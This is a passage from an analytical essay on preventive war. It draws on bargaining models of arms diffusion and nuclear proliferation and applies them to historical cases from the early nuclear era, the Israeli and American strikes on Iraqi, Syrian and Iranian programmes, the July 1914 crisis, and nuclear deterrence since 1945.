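In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) build a fuller model in which new weapons reach each side at random. War depends on the shift in power that states expect, so a state may attack to prevent a shift that would never have come, or hold back and be surprised by one that does. Fearon's declining state fears only a bad peace, but in this model a state can also fight now because it expects later wars, in which the next weapon may favour the other side.

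Bas and Coe take their clearest example from tribal warfare rather than great-power conflict. In the early nineteenth century, some Maori tribes in New Zealand bought muskets from European ships and attacked tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that they attacked partly because the next ship might arm their rivals. The model also implies that war can be more likely before either side has the weapon than after one side gets it, if one side is much closer to getting it. They apply this to the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt, when Israel's nuclear programme was far ahead. Some historians think that Israel feared an Egyptian strike on its reactor at Dimona and attacked partly to prevent it, but Bas and Coe acknowledge that this account is controversial.

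In these examples, the weapon arrives by chance. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival chooses whether to build it. If everyone can see that choice, the threat of preventive attack deters the rival from building, and there is no war. If the rival can build in secret, it may try to finish the weapon before its opponent can stop it, and the opponent may attack on suspicion alone.

That suspicion can be weak. If the one in nine from the earlier arithmetic is instead the chance that a rival is secretly about to finish a weapon, a state attacking at that threshold would be wrong eight times out of nine. If war cost 5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 44 percent. Low-cost wars are therefore dangerous partly because governments will start them on poor evidence. The political scientist David Lake, replying to Debs and Monteiro on the blog Duck of Minerva, lists similar conditions in their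 model: a low cost of war, great uncertainty about the target's programme, and a war that would effectively stop it.

Bas and Coe returned to the problem in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), which models a programme that has to master an early stage and then a final one, while another state only sometimes learns how far it has got. Suppose the programme has a 20 percent chance each year of mastering the early stage, and once there a 10 percent chance each year of producing a bomb. After one year without news, the other state should put the chance that the programme has reached the final stage at 18 percent. That estimate rises to 43 percent after three years and 59 percent after five, although the state has learned nothing except that no bomb has appeared. Eventually the state may attack a programme that never got past the early stage.

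Better intelligence makes such mistakes less likely, but it may also give the programme time to succeed, because an observer that expects good information soon has less reason to attack now. If the final stage of building the bomb becomes easier, the observer may attack so much sooner that the builder is less likely to get it.

### American restraint towards the Soviet Union and China

The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In theory, this gave it an excellent opportunity for preventive war. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a private note about building up a stock of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. High-level officials considered a preventive attack, but the United States never launched one.

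One explanation for why the United States did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union is that it would have been too difficult and dangerous. The United States had demobilised most of its forces and had few atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could have retaliated in western Europe. Other scholars emphasise moral objections to an unprovoked attack that would probably have killed millions of civilians. Bas and Coe think neither explanation is complete. After 1950 the United States needed only two years to expand its forces greatly, and it could have done this in 1946 if it had thought preventive war worthwhile.

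American leaders seem to have seen no hurry to attack. In the late 1940s, intelligence analysts most often expected a Soviet bomb by 1953 and thought 1951 or 1952 unlikely. They knew little about the programme or how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American one. A state in that position should put off war, as in the example with a 2 percent annual risk, and sometimes it will wait too long. The Soviet government understood the danger. It hid its progress and delayed its first test until it had enough material for more bombs, so that the United States could not exploit the interval between the test and a usable arsenal.

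Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show whether the cost of war alone would have deterred the United States. The case is still weaker evidence against the power-shift mechanism than it first appears, because American leaders thought the shift was still several years away.

Soviet behaviour also roughly fits the model, in which a rising state makes concessions until it is stronger and then demands more. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, Moscow avoided provoking the United States to the point of war before it had the bomb, and became much bolder afterwards. In 1950 it approved and supported North Korea's invasion of the South. Stalin had other reasons for confidence by then, including the Communist victory in China, so the bomb may explain only part of the change.

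The temptation to start a preventive war continued after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the United States would have to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment". Powell treats this as a separate commitment problem that requires no shift in power. If two states spend 30 percent of their combined resources each year on deterring each other, and a war would destroy only 20 percent, at least one of them may prefer to fight if it cares enough about the future, because winning would let it stop paying for an army.

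China is a better test of restraint, because the United States expected the Chinese bomb. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy seriously considered using force to disrupt the Chinese programme in the early 1960s. The options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. The United States held back, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Mistaken forecasts cannot explain the restraint, because Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had publicly predicted the test a few weeks earlier.

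Fuhrmann attributes the decision partly to the expected military costs. The size of the shift probably mattered too. A few Chinese bombs would have made China harder to attack, but the United States would still have had an overwhelming nuclear advantage. The shift would have been closer to the fall from 0.5 to 0.45 than to the one from 0.7 to 0.3.

In 1969, during a border conflict with China, the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities but did not go ahead. China already had nuclear weapons, which shows that a small arsenal does not stop a great power from considering an attack.

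### Osirak, Iraq and Syria

States have attacked weaker rivals much more readily. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Iranian aircraft had damaged slightly the year before. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was under international safeguards, but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Saddam Hussein would have used it to make several bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian but did not lead to a wider war, partly because Iraq was already fighting Iran.

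In September 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor at al Kibar that North Korea had helped build and that was not yet operating. Israel had asked the United States to carry out the attack, but President George W. Bush declined. He later wrote that it would have been easy militarily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would have caused severe "blowback". Few governments condemned Israel for its strike, and Syria bulldozed the remains of the site.

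These two raids are the clearest evidence that a weapon still in development can cause an attack that would not otherwise have happened, since without the reactors Israel would have had no target. But they do not fit the idea that states wait to attack until a bomb is close. In the online appendix to their 2016 article, Bas and Coe classify both programmes as early-stage because neither country had completed a suitable reactor. They assume that no potential attacker thought either programme was close to success, by which they mean within about four years of a bomb.

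A likely explanation is that an attack was easiest early on. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had a single facility whose loss would cripple the programme. Bombing a reactor before it starts up also avoids spreading radioactive material. Even if the bomb is many years away, a state has a reason to attack early if it expects attacking to become harder, which can happen long before its rival grows stronger.

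The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was a much larger use of force on weaker evidence. The US government said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and was trying to build nuclear ones, but after the invasion inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro's theory can explain such a war without assuming that American leaders lied or acted irrationally. Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991, the United States expected an easy victory, and an invasion would settle the question for good. In those conditions, even moderate suspicion could be enough to lead to war.

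The theory can explain the war without being the main explanation. Lake had argued earlier that both governments held on to false beliefs when better information was available, which is hard to reconcile with a model of careful calculation. American leaders also had other aims, such as removing Saddam Hussein. The cost estimate was also badly wrong, since the occupation and insurgency proved far more expensive than the invasion. If a government attacks because it underestimates the cost of war, the power-shift model can describe its reasoning but cannot explain the mistake.

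### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran was a harder target than Iraq or Syria. When an attack was still only a possibility, Fuhrmann listed six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom. He also noted that Iran might retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the aim was to roll back a threat to the country's survival. He said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within months or a year. On 22 June American bombers struck Natanz and the Fordow plant near Qom, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. Iran said more than 1,000 of its people had been killed.

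The case combines several of the conditions in the models. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, so it could have moved towards a bomb quickly. It was less clear whether Iran had decided to do so. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel could also expect an attack to be less dangerous than before, because in 2024 it had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, and had damaged Iran's air defences. The timing may therefore owe as much to that opportunity as to any new progress towards a bomb.

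President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. The Pentagon later estimated that they had set the programme back one to two years, and international inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, only eight months after the previous war. When Trump announced the attack, he named Iran's missiles and navy as targets as well as its nuclear ambitions, and he urged Iranians to take over their government. With aims this broad, the nuclear programme cannot be the whole explanation. Still, the quick return to war fits Bas and Coe's passing remark that limited strikes may be less destructive than a decisive war but may also have to be repeated. A strike can leave the attacker less certain about what remains, and in their 2016 model that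 uncertainty is a reason to attack again.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Contrary to what many scholars had argued, they did not find that expected retaliation or international condemnation deterred states.

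According to Fuhrmann's later summary, two features of the target mattered most: a history of violent conflict with the attacker and an authoritarian government. Israel may have suspected Algeria of wanting a bomb, but the two countries had never fought a major war against each other, and Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear facilities. Every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies considered building the bomb or built it. The attacks on Iraq in 2003, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, all after the period in the data, follow the same pattern.

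This pattern fits the sceptics' claim about motive, but hostility alone does not explain why Israel bombed these particular reactors when it did.

The list of attacks also needs sorting before it can be used as evidence about the onset of war. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials. Many were part of the conduct of wars that had already begun for other reasons. Examples include the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, the Iraqi attacks on Iran's Bushehr power plant in the 1980s, and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. Bas and Coe also exclude the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, because they were meant to punish Iraq for defying the Gulf War settlement.

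Sobek, Foster and Robison found in a cross-national analysis that nuclear weapons programmes make military conflict in general more likely. They argue that a programme gives a state's opponents a reason and enough time to settle existing disputes by force before the balance of power changes. But the relationship may partly run the other way, because states that expect to fight have more reason to want the bomb.

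The near misses suggest that the expected consequences of an attack matter more than Fuhrmann and Kreps's result implies. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared international condemnation. In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea. William Perry, then the defence secretary, later said the US government had been prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. But the expected military consequences were one reason it held back, and the two countries reached a temporary agreement instead.

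Separating attacks that governments considered from those they carried out may reconcile these cases with the statistics. A government frightened by a weapons programme may draw up plans for an attack whatever the likely retaliation, and the threat of retaliation may become decisive only when leaders have to approve those plans. Data that combine considered and actual attacks would then partly hide the effect of expected retaliation.

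### What the attacks imply for great powers

Israel, the United States and their partners could attack Iraq, Syria and Iran without risking their own survival, because none of the three targets had nuclear weapons or could have invaded its attacker. In the power-shift model, when a state expects to lose little in a war, even weak evidence of a future threat may be enough for it to attack. The attacks show that leaders sometimes use force because of a weapon that does not yet exist, but they provide much less evidence about whether leaders would do so against an equal.

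There is little direct evidence about great powers. If China counts as one, great powers have seriously considered preventive attacks on each other's nuclear programmes or arsenals at least four times: the United States against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and again in the 1950s, the United States against China in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union against China in 1969. None of these episodes ended in an attack. If each had had an even chance of doing so, there would still have been about a 6 percent chance that all four passed peacefully. The record therefore makes it unlikely that great powers usually attack in such circumstances, but four episodes are too few to show that the risk is small.

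American leaders held back in the 1940s because they thought they had more time, and in the 1960s because a Chinese bomb threatened the United States less than a Soviet one had. Neither reason would apply to a weapon that a great power expected soon and thought would leave it at its rival's mercy. The expected losses from war are a more general restraint. A great power can retaliate against a raid, so its opponent cannot count on the fighting ending there. In the example above, though, the losses have to be enormous to remove the incentive that a large and sudden shift creates.

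A preventive attack on a weaker state could also bring in a great power that protects it, as happened in several of the large wars Lebow studied. According to one disputed account, the Soviet Union flew reconnaissance missions over Israel's nuclear facilities in 1967 to prepare for a strike, which could have brought it into conflict with the United States. In June 2025 neither Russia nor China fought for Iran. Attackers are likely to strike when they expect no great power to intervene, so the absence of intervention so far partly reflects which programmes they attacked and when.

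## July 1914: did railways and mobilization plans cause the war?

The outbreak of the First World War is probably the best evidence that military technology can help cause a great-power war. By many accounts, Germany went to war with Russia and France in August 1914 partly because it expected Russia to become too strong to fight later. But the evidence is difficult to use because, as Lieber (2007) notes in *The New History of World War I*, this one case largely inspired ideas such as the security dilemma and the offense-defense balance. We should therefore expect those ideas to fit it. A poor fit would be more informative, and Lieber thinks they do fit poorly.

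### The decisions of July

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and over the next five weeks a few decisions turned their quarrel into a general war.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Germany promises to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, even if Russia intervenes |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum |
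| 24–25 July | Russia decides to stand by Serbia and begins secret military preparations |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders mobilization against Austria-Hungary, and Britain warns Germany that it would probably join a wider war |
| 30 July | Germany urges Austria-Hungary to negotiate, and Russia orders general mobilization |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop |
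| 1–4 August | Germany declares war on Russia and France and invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

Mobilization meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by rail. Germany's war plan, usually called the Schlieffen Plan, relied on doing this faster than Russia. Most of the German army would try to defeat France in about six weeks, before it had to meet a fully mobilized Russian army. Every day that Russia prepared while Germany waited therefore left less time to defeat France. The plan also called for the rapid capture of Liège, a Belgian fortress on railway lines that the invasion needed. Russia could mobilize and keep its troops on its own side of the border, but Germany could not do the same without giving up its plan.

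One explanation of the war is preemption: railway timetables and a belief in the advantage of attacking made leaders afraid of moving second. If this is right, most of the pressure for war should have come in the last days of July, in response to news of the other side's preparations, and leaders who wanted peace should have felt they were losing control of events.

If Germany's motive was instead prevention, we would expect its leaders to have talked more about the coming years than about days gained or lost in mobilizing. We would also expect them to have feared that Russian rearmament and new railways would ruin Germany's prospects by about 1917, and to have accepted the risk of war in early July, before anyone mobilized.

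A political explanation is that the war resulted from Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia, allies' promises to each other, and German ambition. If these mattered most, changes in what governments wanted should explain why earlier crises ended peacefully and this one did not. The three explanations can all be partly true, since a government may accept the risk of war for one reason and start fighting on a particular day for another.

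### Fear of moving second

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, argues that a false belief in the advantage of attacking was a principal cause of the war. He finds that every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913, although recent wars in South Africa and Manchuria had shown how well modern firearms protected entrenched defenders.

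Some soldiers explained this evidence away. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, argued that faster-firing guns helped attackers. In his example, if 2,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders each fire one shot a minute, the attackers have a surplus of 1,000 bullets. If everyone fires ten shots a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. But the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, and Foch's calculation ignores that defenders can shoot from trenches at men crossing open ground.

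Van Evera counts a mobilization as preemptive if a government orders it because it fears the other side will get ahead. In his account, the temptation to mobilize first depends on whether a state can prepare in secret, how much its head start changes the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio would allow it to take or hold. If everyone can see a mobilization begin and match it the same day, nobody gains much by going first.

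Russia's conduct fits this account well. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg describes how Russia tried to get as far as it could with its military preparations before Germany responded. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy during such preparations. On 30 July 1914 the French urged Russia to say it was slowing its preparations while quietly continuing them.

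Germany found out anyway. Its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, warned on 28 July that the military situation was getting worse by the day. Trachtenberg concludes that the German generals who demanded action were largely reacting to what they had learned about Russia, and that historians who saw only a wish to start the war have missed this.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *1914 Revisited* (1986), agrees that the war plans called for huge, rapid offensives that left little time for diplomacy, but in explaining those plans he gives more weight to alliances than to a mistaken faith in attack. If Germany sent most of its army against France, Russia could help its ally only by attacking Germany quickly. A Russian army that stayed behind its own border would have been safer, but France might have lost the war. In Sagan's account, Russia needed an offensive plan to keep its promise to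 France, even if its generals had not overestimated the advantages of attacking.

### Did governments lose control?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable", and Barbara Tuchman wrote that military schedules dragged leaders forward as they tried to back away. The best evidence for this view comes from the night of 29–30 July. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had supported Austria-Hungary for weeks, believing that Russia was bluffing. When he learned that Russia had ordered mobilization against Austria-Hungary, he demanded, at three in the morning, that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was also offering to secure satisfaction for Austria-Hungary through mediation. Russia ordered general mobilization later that day, before either effort had achieved anything. Bethmann told Prussian ministers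 that all the governments were peaceable but that "control had been lost".

Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's order cut short talks that might have succeeded, but he points out that the talks had become serious only because Russia had begun to mobilize. The same measures that convinced Bethmann that Russia was not bluffing also convinced the German generals that they were running out of time. The military preparations were therefore part of the negotiation, not an outside interruption of it. Until the last days, no government had given much thought to terms that might satisfy Austria-Hungary and leave Serbia independent.

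Leaders also knew that they were taking risks. Russia would not have tried to hide its preparations if it had thought them harmless. The historian Holger Herwig writes in *The Marne, 1914* that no government, when it decided for war, mentioned being forced to fight by a military timetable. Schuker (2014), in *World War I Anniversary*, likewise rejects the idea that the world blundered into the war. Lieber denies that German leaders lost control or attacked for fear that their enemies would move first.

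Lieber probably goes too far. Moltke's warning shows that German generals did worry about falling behind, even if they did not expect Russia to invade that week. Mobilization plans plausibly left the diplomats with several fewer days, and Trachtenberg thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently. But the plans cannot explain why Germany had backed Austria-Hungary three weeks earlier, when no great power had begun to mobilize.

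### Did leaders expect a short war?

If a belief in easy conquest caused the war, the state that attacked first should have been confident of a quick victory. The documentary evidence on Germany is mixed. Van Evera quotes Bethmann predicting a "brief storm", but in April 1913 Bethmann told the German parliament that a world war would make all earlier wars look like a childish game.

Moltke was even more pessimistic. In 1905 he predicted that a war with France alone would be long and would exhaust Germany even if it won. In May 1914 Austria-Hungary's chief of staff asked him what he would do if the attack in the west failed and Russia invaded from the east. Moltke shrugged and replied that he would do what he could. According to the historian Stig Förster, whose research Trachtenberg uses, some studies by the German General Staff had concluded that the German army could not surround and destroy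 the French army as the Schlieffen Plan required.

Lieber infers that German leaders went to war almost certain that it would be long and bloody. The evidence seems to support a weaker claim, that the army's leaders doubted a quick victory and knew a long war was possible. Germany had made few economic preparations for a long war and had barely coordinated its plans with Austria-Hungary, which would be unusual for a government that was sure of one. Förster himself finds the combination of pessimism and poor preparation hard to explain rationally.

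French generals were more confident. They expected their side to win a short war, and in September 1912 their general staff had concluded that a war over Serbia would put Germany and Austria-Hungary at the mercy of France and Russia. This is a problem for the perceptual version of offense-defense theory, because the most optimistic army belonged to a state that was waiting for Germany to attack.

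The evidence weakens the claim about preemption less. A general who expects a long and terrible war may still think he would do worse by letting two enemies finish their preparations. In Fearon's terms, Moltke could have put a low value on attacking and a lower one on defending.

### Fear of Russian growth

Bethmann said in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He recalled that the generals had claimed Germany could still fight without defeat in 1914 but not two years later. He had reason to blame the army, but evidence from before the war supports him. Moltke told Jagow, the foreign secretary, in 1914 that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them.

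Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards its western border, a programme Germany expected to be complete by about 1917. The railways threatened the Schlieffen Plan, which could work only while Russia was slow to mobilize. If Russia cut its mobilization from six weeks to four, for example, Germany would have two weeks less to defeat France. Railways therefore made each day matter in a crisis and also gave Germany a reason to prefer war in 1914 to war in 1917.

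As a rough illustration, suppose that Germany expected its chance of winning to fall steadily from 50 percent in 1914 to 30 percent in 1917. Assume also the earlier numbers for the power-shift model, and a war that does each side damage equal to a tenth of the stake's total future value. Germany's rivals could then only just have prevented an attack, by giving up the whole stake for the first year. With a steeper fall, no concession would have been enough.

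Germany could have responded to its decline by spending more on its army. The historian Niall Ferguson calculates that it spent only 3.5 percent of its national income on defence just before the war, and argues that its political institutions, not a lack of money, kept it from spending more. If he is right, weapons and railways created the danger, but domestic politics made war seem like the only possible response.

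Historians disagree about whether Bethmann wanted the war he got. Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that he thought in preventive terms, and Otte believes he hoped to confine the fighting to Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Most historians now accept that, at least in early July, German leaders thought a local war was possible. Jarausch, in *The illusion of limited war* (1969, reissued 2012), calls Bethmann's policy a calculated risk. The preventive motive helps explain why he could accept such a risk. If Russia backed down, Germany's ally would win a diplomatic victory, and if Russia fought, the war would at least come before Germany's position worsened.

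In the debate with Trachtenberg, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited victory over Serbia. The historian Stephen Schuker answers the preventive-war argument in general by arguing that Germany had no intelligence showing that a stronger Russia would be hostile. This is a fair criticism of Germany's judgement, but even a friendly Russia could not have guaranteed how it would use its strength after 1917.

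### Why both sides thought the moment was good

Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why every continental great power saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. If delay favoured Russia, France and Russia should have wanted to wait, yet Noël de Castelnau, a senior French general, told his government on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic occasion. Snyder argues that worries about allies and domestic politics shaped each government's calculations, and he thinks the case shows the limits of the bargaining theory of war.

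Worries about allies can resolve much of the contradiction. Suppose that France and Russia together had a 55 percent chance of winning in 1914 and a 70 percent chance in 1917, and that France alone would have only a 20 percent chance. Russia was sure to fight over Serbia in 1914, but if French leaders saw only an even chance that it would join a war over something else in 1917, they would put their chance of winning that war at 45 percent. German leaders who expected to face both enemies in either year would see their own chance fall from 45 to 30 percent. Both governments would prefer to fight in 1914.

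The claim that everyone favoured war in 1914 is less certain. Jack Levy questioned it in an exchange with Snyder, *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (2015), and some evidence supports his doubts. Castelnau privately thought that France would be better prepared in another year. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in meetings during the crisis but tried to warn the foreign minister through other channels that the army was weak. Copeland also distinguishes wanting a war from wanting it soon because it seems inevitable. French and Russian leaders mostly had the second attitude, which would have mattered less if they had trusted Germany to keep the peace.

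### Serbia, alliances and German ambition

The political explanation starts with Serbian nationalists, who wanted to unite the South Slavs, many of whom lived in Austria-Hungary. In November 1912 the French minister in Belgrade reported a belief among Serbs that the Balkan war then under way would eventually lead to catastrophe for Austria. Trachtenberg therefore thinks Austria-Hungary had good reason to believe its stability required a drastic change in Serbian policy. Russia could not allow Serbia's destruction without giving up its own position in the Balkans, and Russian newspapers and educated opinion pressed the government to defend fellow Slavs. Alliances then brought in Germany and France.

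The role of German ambition is more controversial. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had used the assassination to start a war for world power, partly to hold off socialism at home. Few historians still accept the domestic part. Bethmann predicted in June 1914 that a world war would strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple some thrones. The French historian Raymond Poidevin searched German archives extensively and found no document in which business leaders called for war.

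Scholars still dispute Germany's wider responsibility. Samuel Williamson, in *The Outbreak of the First World War* (2014), thinks the older view that Germany was fully responsible is eroding, while Lieber argues that Germany provoked the war to dominate the continent. If Lieber is right, Russian growth may have affected when Germany acted, but it did not create that aim.

### What had changed since the earlier crises

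The great powers had come through several dangerous disputes in the previous decade with much the same weapons.

| Crisis | Dispute | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | Germany challenged French control of Morocco | Germany got the international conference it had demanded, but had to accept a settlement that mostly favoured France |
| 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina | Russia gave way under German pressure |
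| 1912–13 | Serbia expanded in the Balkan Wars and sought a port on the Adriatic | Germany restrained Austria-Hungary, and Serbia gave up the port |

Armies already had machine guns, fast-firing artillery and railways in 1905, and the offensive doctrines that Van Evera describes were spreading by then, so these cannot explain on their own why war came in 1914. Military planning, however, had changed more recently. France adopted a more offensive strategy from 1912, and in 1913 Russia approved rules for a "preparatory period" before mobilization. *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (1914-1918-online, 2014) describes how these rules developed. They gave Russia a way to start preparing early that it had lacked at the height of the previous crisis. Governments' plans for using railways had changed more than the railways themselves.

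Relative power had changed more. In 1905 Russia was losing a war with Japan and facing a revolution, so Germany had an excellent opportunity to attack France and did not take it. This counts against the idea that Germany would seize any good chance to dominate Europe. It fits better with the idea that Germany fought a preventive war in 1914 against a rising Russia, because Germany had less reason for alarm while Russia was so weak. By 1914 Russia had recovered and was about to become much stronger.

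The political changes are at least as striking. Pyotr Stolypin, Russia's prime minister until 1911, had insisted on avoiding war. His successor, Vladimir Kokovtsov, argued against risky military measures in November 1912, and the tsar dismissed him in early 1914. French leaders had also become more willing to support Russia in the Balkans. Germany had restrained Austria-Hungary in 1912 and 1913 but encouraged it in July 1914. *Beginning the Great War* (Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014) discusses a December 1912 meeting at which the kaiser and his commanders talked of war. Nearly all historians have abandoned Fischer's interpretation of this meeting as a decision to fight later.

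Some of this new political will came from shifts in the balance of power. French leaders thought they could take a tough line because their military position was so strong, and Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary partly because it feared its own position would worsen. Russia fits this pattern less well. Trachtenberg thinks most of its leaders were ready for a confrontation over Serbia almost regardless of the military odds. The assassination also gave Austria-Hungary a reason to act that was unrelated to any change in armaments.

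Technology could have raised the risk of war in every crisis even though the first three ended peacefully. Suppose that politics alone would have given each of the four crises a 10 percent chance of ending in general war, and that rigid mobilization plans raised this to 25 percent. The chance that the first three would all pass peacefully would still have been 42 percent, but the chance of war in at least one of the four would have risen from 34 to 68 percent.

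## Did nuclear weapons make great-power war less likely?

In 1914, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Moltke went to war that year fearing that Germany would lose, but he had no reason to fear that Russia could destroy Berlin in an afternoon while the Russian army was retreating. Nuclear weapons made that possible. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that the ability to destroy cities without first defeating an army mattered more than the size of the explosions.

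The effect depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, for example by launching them from submarines the attacker could not find. Invading a state with this capability is extremely dangerous, no matter how badly its army is doing.

In the bargaining model, even a small nuclear risk can matter. In the earlier example, both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Suppose a war has a 1 percent chance of becoming a nuclear exchange, which would cost each side 20 times what the stake is worth. That adds 0.2 to each side's expected cost, and the range widens to between 0.3 and 0.9. If the chance is 5 percent, each side would do better to give up the whole stake than to fight. But if A could destroy all of B's nuclear weapons first, only B would bear the extra cost, and A would find war as attractive as before.

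This may also explain why a defensive advantage seems to have kept the peace after 1945 but not in the eighteenth century. Fortresses made conquest difficult, but kings could fight over border provinces without much danger to themselves. Fearon points out that even a war on a nuclear state's border puts its cities at some risk. Nuclear weapons make conquest harder and the worst outcome of a war far worse, and he thinks both effects discourage war.

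### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares a major conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the larger, stronger or more skilful side tends to win. A severe conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the result depends on resolve at least as much as on strength.

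Suppose a government would lose 50 times as much in a nuclear war as it would gain by winning a dispute. If standing firm carries a risk r of nuclear war and otherwise wins the dispute, the government does better by standing firm than by giving in when 1 − r > 50r, or when r is below about 2 percent. A government that values the stake three times as much, but would lose the same amount in a nuclear war, would accept a risk of almost 6 percent. This more committed government should get its way even if its army is much weaker, provided both governments know how much the other cares.

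Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population less than half the size of South Korea's, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion even without an ally, because Kim Jong Un probably cares more about keeping power than any outsider cares about removing him. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it make Kim give up his.

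North Korea is an imperfect test, however, because Seoul is so close to the border that the North could do it terrible damage with conventional missiles. In 1994, twelve years before North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon, the expected losses from a war helped dissuade the United States from attacking.

If Fearon is right, the sceptics' view that politics and resolve decide whether states fight fits the nuclear age better than earlier periods, because a government that cares a great deal about a dispute can now resist a much stronger opponent. But resolve matters this much because of nuclear weapons, so the example supports the sceptics' account of what decides a crisis but is also evidence against their view that weapons don't matter.

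War is still possible in the auction. Fearon expects the risk to grow with how much both sides care about the dispute, and gives Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples. He also doubts that defenders will always outbid attackers. Most governments would run greater risks to keep territory than to take it, but a government that challenges a nuclear power has shown that it is unusually determined.

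### Seventy-three years without a great-power war

Great powers last fought one another in the Korean War, which American and Chinese armies fought until the armistice of July 1953. The more often great powers would have fought without nuclear weapons, the more surprising it is that they have not fought since. If wars start independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of none in 73 years is e^(−73λ). Fearon used Levy's catalogue of wars to compare European periods, and rates based on that catalogue give very different values for this chance.

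| Assumed rate | Great-power wars a year | Expected number in 73 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 1648–1789 | 0.14 | 10.2 | 0.004% |
| As in 1900–1953 | 0.09 | 6.6 | 0.1% |
| As in 1815–1913 | 0.04 | 2.9 | 5% |
| Half the 1815–1913 rate | 0.02 | 1.5 | 23% |

If the rate of great-power war before the French Revolution is the baseline, luck almost certainly doesn't explain the peace since 1945. But most of the fall from that rate had happened by 1815, long before nuclear weapons existed. At the nineteenth-century rate, we would expect only about three great-power wars since 1945, and the chance of having none would be about one in twenty. If something other than nuclear weapons had already halved that rate, the peace would need little explanation beyond luck.

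Starting the count in 1953 also leaves out the Korean War, which took place in the nuclear age. Counting from 1945 to 2026 gives one great-power war in 81 years. At the nineteenth-century rate, the chance of one or fewer such wars in that period would be about 17 percent. The American atomic arsenal did not stop China from attacking American troops in Korea in 1950. But China had no bomb and could not threaten American cities, so the war is weak evidence about what happens when both sides can retaliate.

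The peace is long but has some precedent. Fearon notes that the great powers fought no serious war against each other from 1815 to 1853 or, excluding the Russo-Japanese War, from 1871 to 1914.

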